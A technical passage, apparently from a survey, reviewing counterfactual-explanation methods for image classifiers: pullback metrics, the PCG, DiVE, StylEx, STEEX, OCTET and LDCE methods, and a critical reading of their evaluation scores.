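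Changing the layout doesn't affect this length. In the hair example, the stretch makes the move ten times longer and the change in the picture per unit ten times smaller, so the two cancel. Syrota and colleagues prove the general result for generators that produce the same set of images and never produce the same image from two different codes. Their face model was an ordinary VAE, which doesn't guarantee the second condition, but its geodesic distances were still the steadier ones. On those faces, though, the pictures along a geodesic looked much like those along a straight line.

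The pullback metric still needs some way of comparing neighbouring pictures. The formula above uses $L_2$ on pixels, so an even brightening still counts for more than a blotch. One can replace pixels with the features $h$ of a network:

$$M_h(z)=J^{\top}J_h^{\top}J_h\,J,$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The length of a path is then the total change in features along it. As Syrota and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of image distance directly affects the result. The pullback removes the arbitrary layout of the code, and leaves open which changes should count as large.

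### Gradient descent with a pullback metric

Pegios and colleagues built the pullback metric into the latent search. Their update is

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell.$$

The inverse matrix corrects for the layout. If we leave out the normalisation, one step moves the picture by $-\eta\,J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient as before. This is just the part of the pixel gradient that lies in the tangent space, because the singular values cancel. In the last section's example, hair had singular value 1, lighting had 3, and the gradient was $(2,1)$. Plain descent moved the picture by $(2,9)$, mostly in lighting. The corrected step moves it by $(2,1)$. (Dividing by $\|r\|_2$ brings some of the layout back, since it fixes the step length in code units, but the direction of travel stays correct.)

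Small singular values kept a normalizing flow's search near the data, and cancelling them removes that constraint. A flow's Jacobian is square and invertible, so $J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. The corrected search therefore takes the same steps as a pixel search and finds the same adversarial examples, so the method needs another way to stay near the data.

Pegios and colleagues use a VAE with a short code and add a term for the decoder's uncertainty. The decoder gives each output value a mean $\mu(z)$ and a spread $\sigma(z)$, and the metric becomes

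$$M(z)=J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma.$$

The first version of the metric uses a $\sigma$ that is small near the training codes and grows away from them, so a path through a gap in the data is long. On a wavy surface with a hole, ordinary descent had gone through the hole, and this metric made that route long. A second version measures change in the last hidden layer of the classifier under study instead of in the raw data. It should make distances larger near the decision boundary, where that layer changes quickly.

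The main comparison used tables. One data set, Adult, has 13 facts about each person in a census, and the classifier predicts whether their income exceeds $50,000. The other, Give Me Some Credit, has 10 facts about each borrower and concerns financial distress. The VAEs had five-number codes. On Adult, the researchers ran 7,859 searches with each method, and after 100 steps without a distance term the results were:

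| Search | Distance to nearest training record | $L_2$ distance from original | Flip rate | Mean confidence in target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 0.33 | 2.58 | 99% | 0.94 |
| Pullback of data distance | 0.06 | 0.79 | 96% | 0.85 |
| Pullback of classifier features | 0.07 | 0.73 | 95% | 0.83 |

The pullback searches stayed much closer to real records, partly because they went less far into the target class. Pegios and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal confidence, and on Adult the pullback searches still stayed closer to the data and to the original. On the credit data the gap was much smaller. The distance to the nearest training record fell from 0.026 to about 0.02, and the flip rate fell from 100% to about 91%.

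These experiments support the idea that the metric keeps a search near the data when the code is short and the decoder's uncertainty is reliable. They do not test images, and the researchers say existing ways of handling that uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces.

### Geodesics in the features of a robust network

A counterfactual that stays near the data can still be an adversarial example. A generator may draw a cat whose fur differs from the original's in ways that nobody would notice, and the classifier may call it a dog. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, published in January 2026, Zaher and colleagues argue that both earlier pullback metrics allow this. A search can exploit one because pixel distance tracks human perception poorly, and the other because the features of an ordinary classifier can change a great deal under noise that people cannot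 see.

They solve this by taking the features from a robust network, meaning one trained adversarially. Small amounts of noise change its features less, and earlier work had found that its gradients follow visible structure more closely. The paper takes one theoretical explanation from Srinivas and colleagues, which is that a network trained to be steadier off the data manifold than along it must have gradients that lie roughly along the manifold.

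The robust network only measures distance. The classifier under study is a separate, ordinary network. With $h_k$ for the features of layer $k$ and $N_k$ for their number, the metric is

$$M_R(z)=J^{\top}\Big(\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}J_{h_k}^{\top}J_{h_k}\Big)J.$$

The default version uses the first layer and all four later stages of a robust ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet photographs. Dividing by $N_k$ stops a layer from dominating just because it is large.

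The method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), begins with a real picture of the target class and works back towards the original:

1. Encode the original picture and the target-class picture, and place a chain of codes on the straight line between them. The standard chain has ten steps.
2. For 200 optimisation steps, hold both ends still and adjust the codes between them to minimise the path's energy, $E=\frac12\sum_i\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k\,\delta t}\|h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\|_2^2$, where $\delta t$ is one divided by the number of steps in the chain.
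3. For another 300 steps, release the target end and minimise $E+\lambda\,\ell(f(G(z_T)),y')$, where $z_T$ is the code at that end. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.
4. Each time $\lambda$ grows, find the picture on the path that is closest to the original and already has the target label. Make it the new end, and add codes to restore the length of the chain.

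Minimising the energy pulls the chain tight, while the classifier loss keeps its end in the target class. When $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two, was fixed at 0.0001, the end stayed in the target class in only 37% of cases, compared with 95% under the growing schedule.

Starting the search from a picture in the target class keeps it from stopping at the first place where the label changes, but the result could then depend on which picture is chosen. Zaher and colleagues tested this by running the search from 15 different target pictures for each original. Across three tasks, the counterfactuals were on average 0.21 to 0.31 times as far apart in LPIPS as random pictures of the target class. The choice of target picture therefore still has some effect, but the search removes most of the variation.

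### What the scores measured

The main tests used StyleGAN generators on photographs of animals, human faces and plant leaves. They compared PCG with REVISE, with the plain descent of Dombrowski and colleagues, and with both Riemannian searches from Pegios and colleagues. Zaher and colleagues had to rewrite the last two for a GAN, and their version lacks the uncertainty term that had penalized crossing gaps in the data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method.

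One of the scores is new. The Manifold Alignment Score (MAS) takes the change $v$ from the original to the counterfactual, either in pixels or in a network's features, and asks how much of it lies in the tangent space at the original:

$$\mathrm{MAS}=\frac{\|Pv\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2},$$

where $P$ is the projection onto that tangent space. A score of 1 means that the whole change lies in directions in which the generator could start to move.

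A low MAS is hard to interpret because it can occur even when both pictures lie on the generator's image set. On the parabola, the change from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,1)$ is $(2,0)$, while the tangent at the start points along $(1,-2)$. The MAS is 0.2, although both points lie on the curve. Every search in the comparison returns a picture produced by the generator, so every result is on the image set. The score partly measures how far the set curves between the two pictures, which tends to favour short moves.

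For the animal photographs, with StyleGAN2, the results were:

| Method | Pixel $L_2$ distance | Standard-feature distance | Robust-feature distance | MAS, pixels | MAS, standard features | MAS, robust features | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 98% |
| Plain descent | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 92% |
| Riemannian, pixels | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 96% |
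| Riemannian, classifier features | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 95% |

Much of the table follows from what each method minimises. REVISE penalises pixel distance and has the lowest pixel $L_2$. The Riemannian search on pixels has the best pixel alignment, and PCG does far better than the others in robust features. To limit this effect, Zaher and colleagues computed the feature distances with two networks not used in the search. But the robust network was adversarially trained, so it probably has many of the same biases as the network that guided PCG. The main text describes the feature space for the robust MAS as the one PCG induces, but an appendix calls it independent.

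PCG's results in standard features are better evidence, because it had the shortest distance there on all three data sets without optimising for it. It also had the lowest pixel $L_1$ on all three, and on the animals its average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.24, against 0.59 for the next best method. Its counterfactuals also looked more like the target class. In the features of a separate robust network, they were on average closer to their 16 nearest target-class photographs than to their 16 nearest others by a margin of 0.74, while no other method exceeded 0.05. Another table gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same default setting, so the size of the margin is uncertain, but PCG has a clear lead with either figure.

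The evidence on smoothness is harder to accept. Between the same end pictures, the average LPIPS change per step was 0.07 along PCG's path and 0.51 along a straight line in code space. Yet the end pictures were only 0.24 apart on average, so each step of the straight path would have to change the picture about twice as much as the entire edit does. Syrota and colleagues used a different kind of generator and found that straight and geodesic paths between faces looked nearly the same. PCG's paths may well be smoother, but I would not rely on a sevenfold difference.

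Another experiment suggests that a poor edit can come from the classifier's gradient as well as from the geometry of the code. When Zaher and colleagues ran plain descent on a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, its robust MAS rose from 0.17 to 0.74, compared with 0.89 for PCG on an ordinary classifier. Switching to a robust classifier doesn't help someone who needs to explain the ordinary one.

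PCG took 3.4 minutes per picture at 512 by 512 pixels on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and used 23.4 GB of memory. Plain descent took 1.6 minutes. The Riemannian search took 5.7 minutes because it solves a system of equations involving $M(z)$ at every step. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, PCG took 7.8 minutes. At 512 by 512, it took 10.9 minutes with a chain of 25 steps instead of ten. Longer chains were only slightly smoother. Training a generator from scratch took about 140 more H100-hours.

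The method also needs a robust network trained on similar images, because such a network is robust only to small changes in images like those it was trained on. One trained on ImageNet photographs may therefore be unreliable for X-rays. Zaher and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work because these models have several latent spaces and it is unclear which one the metric should be defined on.

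By these computed scores, a search that follows a pullback metric gives more realistic results than plain descent, and robust features improve them further on photographs, but neither set of experiments included human viewers. Researchers could fairly easily show people a hair edit and a beard edit of equal length, measured in robust features, and ask which is the larger change. The answer may depend on what the viewers want to know, and people who edit a picture themselves do not necessarily make the smallest possible change.

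## Visual factors found in the codes of VAEs and GANs

Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled pictures can't guarantee a readable code, but between 2021 and 2023 several groups built counterfactual methods on codes that seemed readable enough. One unit of such a code may stand for a single number, a region of the picture or a whole object. These methods use VAEs and GANs as generators. Newer work tends to use diffusion models but still gives codes meaning in the same ways.

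### DiVE: several edits of one code

Most searches for a counterfactual for a smile classifier add a smile to the face. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such an edit trivial because it changes the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect. The edit confirms that the classifier responds to smiles but doesn't help explain its mistakes. A non-trivial counterfactual changes the label without changing the smile, for instance by altering hair colour, which points to a fault in the classifier.

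Their method, DiVE, works as follows:

1. Train a β-TCVAE on unlabelled pictures. This is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the numbers in the code, meant to push each factor into its own number.
2. Encode the original picture $x$ as $z$, and give it $n$ separate perturbations $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$. Each one decodes to its own edited picture, $x_i=G(z+\varepsilon_i)$.
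3. Adjust all the perturbations together by gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),y'\big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|x-x_i\|_1+\gamma\|\varepsilon_i\|_1\big)+\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The term weighted by $\gamma$ favours edits that change few of the code's numbers, so it matters whether the code is disentangled, unlike in a plain gradient search. The term weighted by $\alpha$ is zero when all the perturbations are perpendicular, so if one edit changes the hair, the others have to change something else.

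Neither term rules out trivial edits. A smile may take up several numbers of the code, and then $n$ perpendicular edits can all be smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each number affects the classifier, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a classifier with two classes, where $p(z)=f(G(z))$ is the probability of one of them, the entry for number $j$ works out as

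$$F_{jj}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\partial p/\partial z_j)^2}{p(1-p)}\right],$$

averaged over many pictures. The numbers with the largest values probably control the classified attribute itself. One version of DiVE sorts the numbers by influence, splits them into $n$ groups and lets each edit change only its own group. Another uses the whole matrix to put numbers that act together into the same group. If all the smile numbers end up in one group, the edits confined to other groups have to change the label without a smile.

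Rodríguez and colleagues scored the results with a second network, which they call the oracle. They had trained it on a much larger set of faces, so it was less likely to share the classifier's faults. An edit counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's. By Freiesleben's definitions, these edits resemble adversarial examples in that the classifier gets them wrong, but here the generator is supposed to make the change visible.

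The table gives results for a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as young or not. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. Progressive Exaggeration is an earlier method by Singla and colleagues that feeds the desired change in the classifier's output to a GAN.

| Method | Labelled attributes changed per edit | Non-trivial edits |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5% |
| xGEM search, DiVE's network design | 6.92 | 19% |
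| xGEM search, β-TCVAE | 6.70 | 35% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 44% |
| DiVE, numbers sorted by influence | 4.82 | 43% |
| DiVE, numbers grouped by joint influence | 4.58 | 51% |

The two xGEM rows use the same search with different generators, so they are the best evidence that the β-TCVAE's penalty improved the code. The penalty nearly doubled the share of non-trivial edits but hardly changed the number of attributes per edit. Even the best version of DiVE changed more than four attributes per edit. The labels may account for some of this, because lipstick and heavy make-up overlap and one visible change can count twice. Still, these results don't support the idea that each number in the code controls one factor.

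They also depend on the oracle. Rodríguez and colleagues showed edited pictures to 20 people, asked whether the classified attribute was present, and report a significant correlation between the people's answers and the oracle's. The paper's appendix instead describes a correlation between the oracle and the classifier, which would be a less useful check.

In another experiment, they trained a smile classifier on portraits in which only the men smiled. When DiVE edited faces to get the label "smiling", 22% of the edits also changed the person's gender, according to the oracle. When it edited faces to get the label "not smiling", 36% did. The researchers' own estimates of the classifier's bias were 75% and 67%, respectively, so DiVE detected the bias but greatly underestimated it.

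DiVE's VAE can be trained on different pictures from the classifier, which might help with perfect shortcuts. In the earlier example of large circles and small squares, a VAE trained on other data might be able to draw a large square. Rodríguez and colleagues tested something similar with computer-drawn letters, giving each letter its own set of fonts as a shortcut. They trained the VAE on some letters and used it to explain a classifier of other letters. DiVE still found more non-trivial edits than xGEM.

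### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues chose StyleSpace, a code from StyleGAN2. Each layer of StyleGAN2's generator has its own linear map, which turns the style vector $w$ into coordinates that control the layer's features. StyleSpace consists of the coordinates from all the layers. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had already shown that a single StyleSpace coordinate often controls one visible property, such as hair colour.

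But a generator trained only on pictures may not draw the details that a particular classifier uses. The method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), called StylEx, therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training:

1. An encoder estimates $w$ from a real picture $x$. The classifier's output $C(x)$ joins $w$, and the linear maps turn the two into StyleSpace coordinates, from which the generator draws a reconstruction $x'$.
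2. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together. Besides the usual contest between generator and discriminator, the loss compares $x'$ with $x$ in pixels, in LPIPS and in code, and adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$. This last term is zero when the classifier gives the reconstruction the same probabilities as the original.
3. After training, a procedure called AttFind takes pictures that the classifier does not assign to class $y$. It raises and lowers each coordinate in turn, redraws the picture and records the change in the classifier's score for $y$.
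4. AttFind keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. It then sets aside the pictures on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, until it runs out of pictures or has enough coordinates.

Setting pictures aside keeps the list varied. If glasses already account for one group of portraits, the next coordinate has to account for others.

AttFind also avoids a problem with gradient searches, which can change lipstick along with hair even when the classifier uses only hair. AttFind changes one coordinate at a time and runs the classifier again. Changing a coordinate that controls only lipstick won't affect the score, so AttFind will ignore it, but this works only if the generator has such a coordinate.

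Many of the coordinates it found are easy to name. For a classifier of perceived age, the top coordinate added or removed glasses. For cats and dogs, the top coordinates changed the shape of the eyes, opened or closed the mouth, and made the ears pointed or floppy. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the top four coordinates for Brewer's blackbird matched features listed in the data set's descriptions. Lang and colleagues later had people describe some of these changes in their own words, and their descriptions mostly agreed.

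The most important coordinates for one picture can differ from those for the whole data set. In one portrait, five coordinates each had a considerable effect on perceived age, and they were not the five with the largest average effect. For a leaf labelled sick, three coordinates each had a small effect alone, but changing all three together changed the label to healthy.

Lang and colleagues then counted how often changing up to ten top coordinates changed the classifier's answer, on 1,000 random pictures for each task:

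| Classifier | Standard StyleGAN2, coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' method | Standard StyleGAN2, coordinates chosen by AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| Wild cat species | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 15% | 58% | 91% |
| Perceived gender | 14% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 17% | 93% | 94% |

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten coordinates were usually not enough to change the answer. With 40, it changed for 94% of the pictures.

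Wu and colleagues' method picks the coordinates whose values differ most between labelled groups. A coordinate can differ greatly between groups without affecting the classifier, which probably explains the low figures in the first column. For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. A standard face generator already varies glasses and facial hair, so training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. For leaves and wild cats, the training makes a large difference.

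### Why the classifier changes what the code contains

A generator can produce convincing leaves without the small spots that mark a disease. The discriminator may accept such leaves, and the missing spots add little to the pixel distance. The extra loss term penalizes leaving out the spots, because the classifier's output for the reconstruction then differs from its output for the original. The gradient of that term passes through the classifier, so the generator learns to produce the features the classifier responds to. On retinal scans, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes.

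Giving the generator the classifier's output has another effect. Each layer's coordinates now have the form

$$s=Aw+b\,C(x)+c,$$

where training sets $A$, $b$ and $c$. Part of every coordinate can therefore vary directly with the classifier's answer. In a standard StyleGAN2 there is no such part, and any link between a coordinate and the classifier is left to chance.

The resulting code is specific to one classifier, and explaining another means training another generator. The generator might also satisfy the extra term by adding a faint pattern that the classifier responds to and people overlook, which would mean the method had learned to produce adversarial examples. The discriminator and the reconstruction terms make this harder but don't rule it out. A high flip rate doesn't rule it out either, because adversarial examples have high flip rates too. The better evidence is that people who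 saw the edits could tell what had changed.

### STEEX: one code for each kind of region

Portraits are an easy case because they have one centred object and a fairly regular layout. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain a classifier that decides from a street scene whether a car can move forward or must stop. When they trained DiVE on street scenes of 512 by 256 pixels, its reconstructions were almost uniformly grey.

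STEEX divides up the picture before it searches. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or traffic light, which gives a layout $S$. An encoder then produces a separate code $z_c$ for the appearance of each class, and a generator draws the picture from the layout and the codes. The search keeps the layout fixed and solves

$$\min_{z}\;\ell\big(f(G(S,z)),y'\big)+\lambda\sum_c\|z_c-z_c^0\|_2^2,$$

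where $z_c^0$ is the original code for class $c$. A car cannot move or disappear, but its colour or its lights can change. A user can also allow changes only to chosen classes, for example to ask how the traffic lights would have to look for the decision to change.

The search changed the label in more than 99.5% of cases for each of the five classifiers tested, four of which were face classifiers. On street scenes, the edits mostly changed the colour of traffic lights and the brake lights of the vehicle ahead. When Jacob and colleagues restricted the search to traffic lights, turning a light green was enough to make the classifier output "move forward", even with a stopped car blocking the way. When they restricted it to buildings, the search added a green gleam to a façade to get "move forward" and a red one to get "stop".

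A restricted search, however, keeps editing the chosen region until the label changes. Success therefore shows that the region can affect the classifier, but not that it affected the original decision. The classifier may not have used the façade when it labelled the unedited picture.

Jacob and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They trained three classifiers of perceived age on portraits with everything masked except the top, middle or bottom, and measured how far STEEX moved the code of each facial region. Each region's code has its own scale, which is the layout problem from the previous section, so they compared the same region across classifiers instead of comparing regions with each other. Relative to the other classifiers, the regions that moved most were:

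- hat, hair and background for the classifier that saw the top
- nose, glasses and eyes for the one that saw the middle
- neck, necklace and clothes for the one that saw the bottom

This is stronger support than a set of convincing pictures, because the edits could have pointed to the wrong regions and did not. However, it tests only location, so it can't show whether the classifier used the colour of the hair or its texture.

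### OCTET: one code for each object

STEEX uses the same code for every car in a scene, so if one car's brake lights go on, the others tend to change too. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, gave objects separate codes and allowed the objects to move.

OCTET's generator is a BlobGAN, which builds a scene from a fixed number of blobs, here 40. Each blob $k$ has a style vector $\psi_k$ of 256 numbers and five spatial numbers $\phi_k$, which give its centre (two numbers), size, aspect ratio and angle. The generator draws the blobs as ellipses on a coarse canvas and turns the canvas into a picture. If a blob's size is zero or negative, the blob is absent, so the search can add and remove objects by changing one number smoothly. The generator's training uses no labels or layouts.

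The distance term treats position and style separately for each blob:

$$d(z,z^0)=\sum_{k=1}^{40}\|\phi_k-\phi_k^0\|_1+\|\psi_k-\psi_k^0\|_1.$$

A user can freeze every $\phi_k$ to study only appearance, or every $\psi_k$ to study only position. The user can also free only the blob for one car to find out how that car would have to change.

Zemni and colleagues explained a classifier with four outputs: whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. When the search was free to change everything, it changed the "forward" and "stop" outputs partly by changing the distance to the car in front. When positions were frozen, it changed the brake lights instead. To switch the "turn left" output from yes to no, it moved parked cars on the left closer or added a continuous line to the road.

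In one scene, the car ahead appeared to be braking, but the classifier did not return "stop". Editing only that car brought it closer and made its brake lights more prominent, which changed the output to "stop". When the researchers then let the search change some car blobs that were absent from the scene, it added another vehicle with its brake lights on, which also produced "stop". They had not expected this and thought it might deserve further investigation.

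OCTET can also explain models that are not classifiers. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a network that marks the drivable part of the road. They drew the output they wanted by hand and searched for a scene that would make the network produce it. The edited scenes suggest that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable and a lane behind a double yellow line as not drivable.

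With positions frozen, OCTET's edits stayed closer to the originals in LPIPS than STEEX's did. Zemni and colleagues attribute this to OCTET's separate codes, which let it change one car, while STEEX changes them all. OCTET's pictures were also more realistic as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of two sets of images. When objects could move, the LPIPS distance was often much larger. Moving an object raises LPIPS a lot, although a person might describe the whole edit as "the car is closer". Some changes in the final pictures come from OCTET's encoding of the original rather than from the search.

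### Finding out what a blob stands for

OCTET's supplement describes how Zemni and colleagues worked out which of the unlabelled blobs were cars. They removed each blob from 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each kind disappeared. Removing blob 14, 18, 23, 29, 30 or 35 mainly removed car pixels. They also plotted where each blob's centre fell in 10,000 generated scenes, which suggested that blob 30 was usually a car in the middle and blob 35 a car on the right. Then they moved and resized some of these blobs by hand and checked that the cars moved and changed size.

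This is good evidence for the name "car in the middle", because it comes from changing the code and observing the result. The 256 style numbers still have no names, so if an edit switches on the brake lights, a person has to notice it in the picture.

Later methods also use separate codes for objects. *TACE* (2024) adapts OCTET to medical images. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (ICML 2026) replaces the BlobGAN with a diffusion model and the blobs with "slots", vectors that each represent an object or part. It adds a penalty that keeps the slots close to typical values, because the search can push them to values that no longer produce realistic images.

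### Counterfactual Attacks: labels after the search

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses an existing type of generator without adapting it to the classifier, and uses labels to describe the edits afterwards. Goldwasser and Hooker's search, Counterfactual Attacks, has no distance term and follows the classifier's gradient in code space until the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. They present it as the first counterfactual method to copy the repeated gradient steps of adversarial attacks, but it is very close to the plain gradient descent that Dombrowski and colleagues posted in 2022.

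The newer part is the attribution, which turns the difference between two pictures into a list of scores. For each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick or wavy hair, one trains a predictor $g_a$. The score is

$$\phi_a(x,x')=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{R_a},$$

where $R_a$ is the range of possible values, which is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. For instance, if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score for lipstick is −0.7.

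Training a separate image network for every attribute would take a lot of computation. Goldwasser and Hooker instead found the codes of 10,000 CelebA portraits in a StyleGAN3 and fitted a logistic regression from codes to each label. Each regression gives one direction in code space along which the predicted probability of the attribute rises. The search already produces the edited picture's code, so scoring its attributes takes almost no extra computation.

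To describe a classifier as a whole, they averaged the scores over 100 edits, reversing the sign for edits that lowered the classifier's output. The classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender all associated make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows with the labels "young", "attractive" and "female". Facial hair was among the main attributes for "male".

The scores cover only attributes that have labels. One edit that changed perceived gender clearly shortened the hair, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores did not include this change. The nearest substitute was "wavy hair". Goldwasser and Hooker also removed some labels, including "smiling" and "mouth slightly open", to concentrate on physical features, so the scores cannot show whether the attractiveness classifier responds to smiles.

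A more basic difficulty is that the scores measure what changed in the picture, which may differ from what changed the classifier's answer. In the earlier example with hair and lipstick, an accurate attribution would put lipstick first, although the classifier used only hair. The regressions may add to the problem because most people who wear lipstick in CelebA are women. A direction fitted to the lipstick label could therefore partly track gender, and the lipstick score might fall when a face becomes more masculine even if the lips stay the same. One could check a score by moving the code along the labelled direction alone and rerunning the classifier, much as AttFind does with its coordinates.

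Goldwasser and Hooker suggest confining each gradient step to the labelled directions, so that the labels would account for the whole edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also introduces named concepts before the edit. It guides a diffusion model with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts these concepts and derives the image's label from them.

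### Three sources of meaning

In these methods, an edit can get its meaning from the generator's structure, the classifier's role in training, and names given by people or taken from labels.

| Method | Structure of the code | Does the classifier shape the generator? | Source of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | Numbers trained to be independent | No | Viewers, and an oracle trained on 40 labels |
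| StylEx | StyleSpace coordinates | Yes | Viewers |
| STEEX | One code per class of region | No | Segmentation labels for regions, viewers for the change |
| OCTET | Position and style of each blob | No | A segmentation network for blobs, viewers for the change |
| Counterfactual Attacks | StyleGAN3 codes | No | Regressions on CelebA labels |

The structure of a generator's code determines which visual factors can change separately. OCTET can move a car without repainting it because its code stores position and style as separate numbers. However, this structure does not ensure that the generator draws the details a classifier uses, as the leaf example shows. Involving the classifier in training helps with this, but people may still be unable to recognise the result.

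Names are the easiest part to get wrong, because a name can fit the visible change and still misstate the reason for the classifier's answer. StylEx supports the name "glasses" by showing that people saw glasses appear and that the classifier's score moved when only that coordinate changed. In an attribution from Counterfactual Attacks, only a regression supports the name "lipstick" until someone tests the effect of changing the lipstick alone.

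## Visual factors found in diffusion models and foundation-model embeddings

In work on diffusion models, "latent" can refer to several things, some of which carry much more meaning than others. In latent diffusion, it refers to a compressed copy of the picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, compresses a 256 by 256 pixel picture to a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder is a list of typically 512 numbers with no spatial layout. An encoder learns to produce this code while the generator learns to generate pictures from it. Other methods use an embedding, the list of numbers that an already trained vision model computes from a picture. One common version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, produces 768 numbers.

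Changing the numbers at one grid position mostly affects one small patch of the picture, while changing the semantic code or the embedding can alter the whole picture, for instance by making a face look older.

### Searching the compressed grid

Rombach and colleagues, who introduced latent diffusion, wrote that it lets the model focus on "the important, semantic bits of the data". Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, repeat this as a reason to search the grid instead of the pixels. Their method, LDCE, works with any classifier that supplies gradients and needs no generator trained on the classifier's own data:

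1. Compress the original picture to the grid and add noise.
2. At each denoising step, estimate the clean grid in one go and decode it to a picture. Compute the gradients of the classifier loss and of the pixel distance from the original.
3. Filter the classifier's gradient, as described below.
4. Let the remaining gradient and the distance gradient steer the next denoising step. When no noise is left, decode the grid.

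The filter compares the classifier with the diffusion model's own idea of the target class. Such a model can predict the noise in a picture either with a class label or text prompt $c$, giving $\epsilon_c$, or without one, giving $\epsilon_u$. The difference $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u$ gives the direction in which the picture would come to look more like $c$, which is also what the classifier's gradient is meant to give. Let $g_i$ be the classifier's contribution at grid position $i$. The filter, called consensus guidance, replaces it with

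$$\tilde g_i=\begin{cases}g_i & \text{if }\angle\big(g_i,\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)_i\big)\le\gamma,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest angle allowed.

In a later version of the paper, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, the filter reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance from 21.70 to 14.03 (lower means more realistic), but it also reduced the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. With Stable Diffusion, it reduced the distance from 38.0 to 21.0 and the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%. The paper's comparisons with other methods are less reliable. For example, the preprint reports a flip rate of 84.0% for the competing method DVCE, while the later version reports 99.6%.

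The edits did help find mistakes. ResNet-50 had labelled some young bald eagles as kites, and LDCE's edits towards "bald eagle" gave them white heads, which young eagles don't have. Other edits suggested that the network confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas, and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. To check, Schrodi and colleagues collected 50 pictures from the internet and found error rates of 88% for the eagles, 74% for the spoons and 48% for the sandals. Retraining the network's last layer on half of the pictures reduced the errors on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%.

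The researchers also tested whether glasses affected a classifier's estimate of age. Counterfactual edits that moved its output towards "young" had removed glasses, and those that moved it towards "old" had added them. They then used a separate editing program to change only the glasses in 100 portraits. Adding glasses to young people moved the classifier's output 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from old people moved it 8.7% towards "young". This is better evidence than the counterfactuals alone, which can change several things at once.

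The filter may hide the faults a developer is looking for. It deletes the classifier's signal wherever that signal conflicts with the diffusion model's, which will often happen when the classifier is faulty and the diffusion model represents the class more accurately. For example, a classifier might recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. Stable Diffusion probably doesn't associate the word "horse" with that watermark, so the filter would remove this part of the gradient.

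Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that LDCE's filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but point out that it adds no features of its own. They suggest repeating LDCE with different noise, because a feature suppressed in one run may appear in another. DVCE, by contrast, uses a second, adversarially trained classifier as a guide. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the classifier under study from DVCE, the edited pictures looked very similar to the earlier ones.

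### Does the grid make edits semantic?

Farid and colleagues tested this by following the gradient directly in the grid, without the diffusion model, and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Adding the diffusion model made the changes more meaningful, but the edits were still blurry and unrealistic without the filter. This suggests that the meaningful, realistic edits come mostly from the denoising and the filter.

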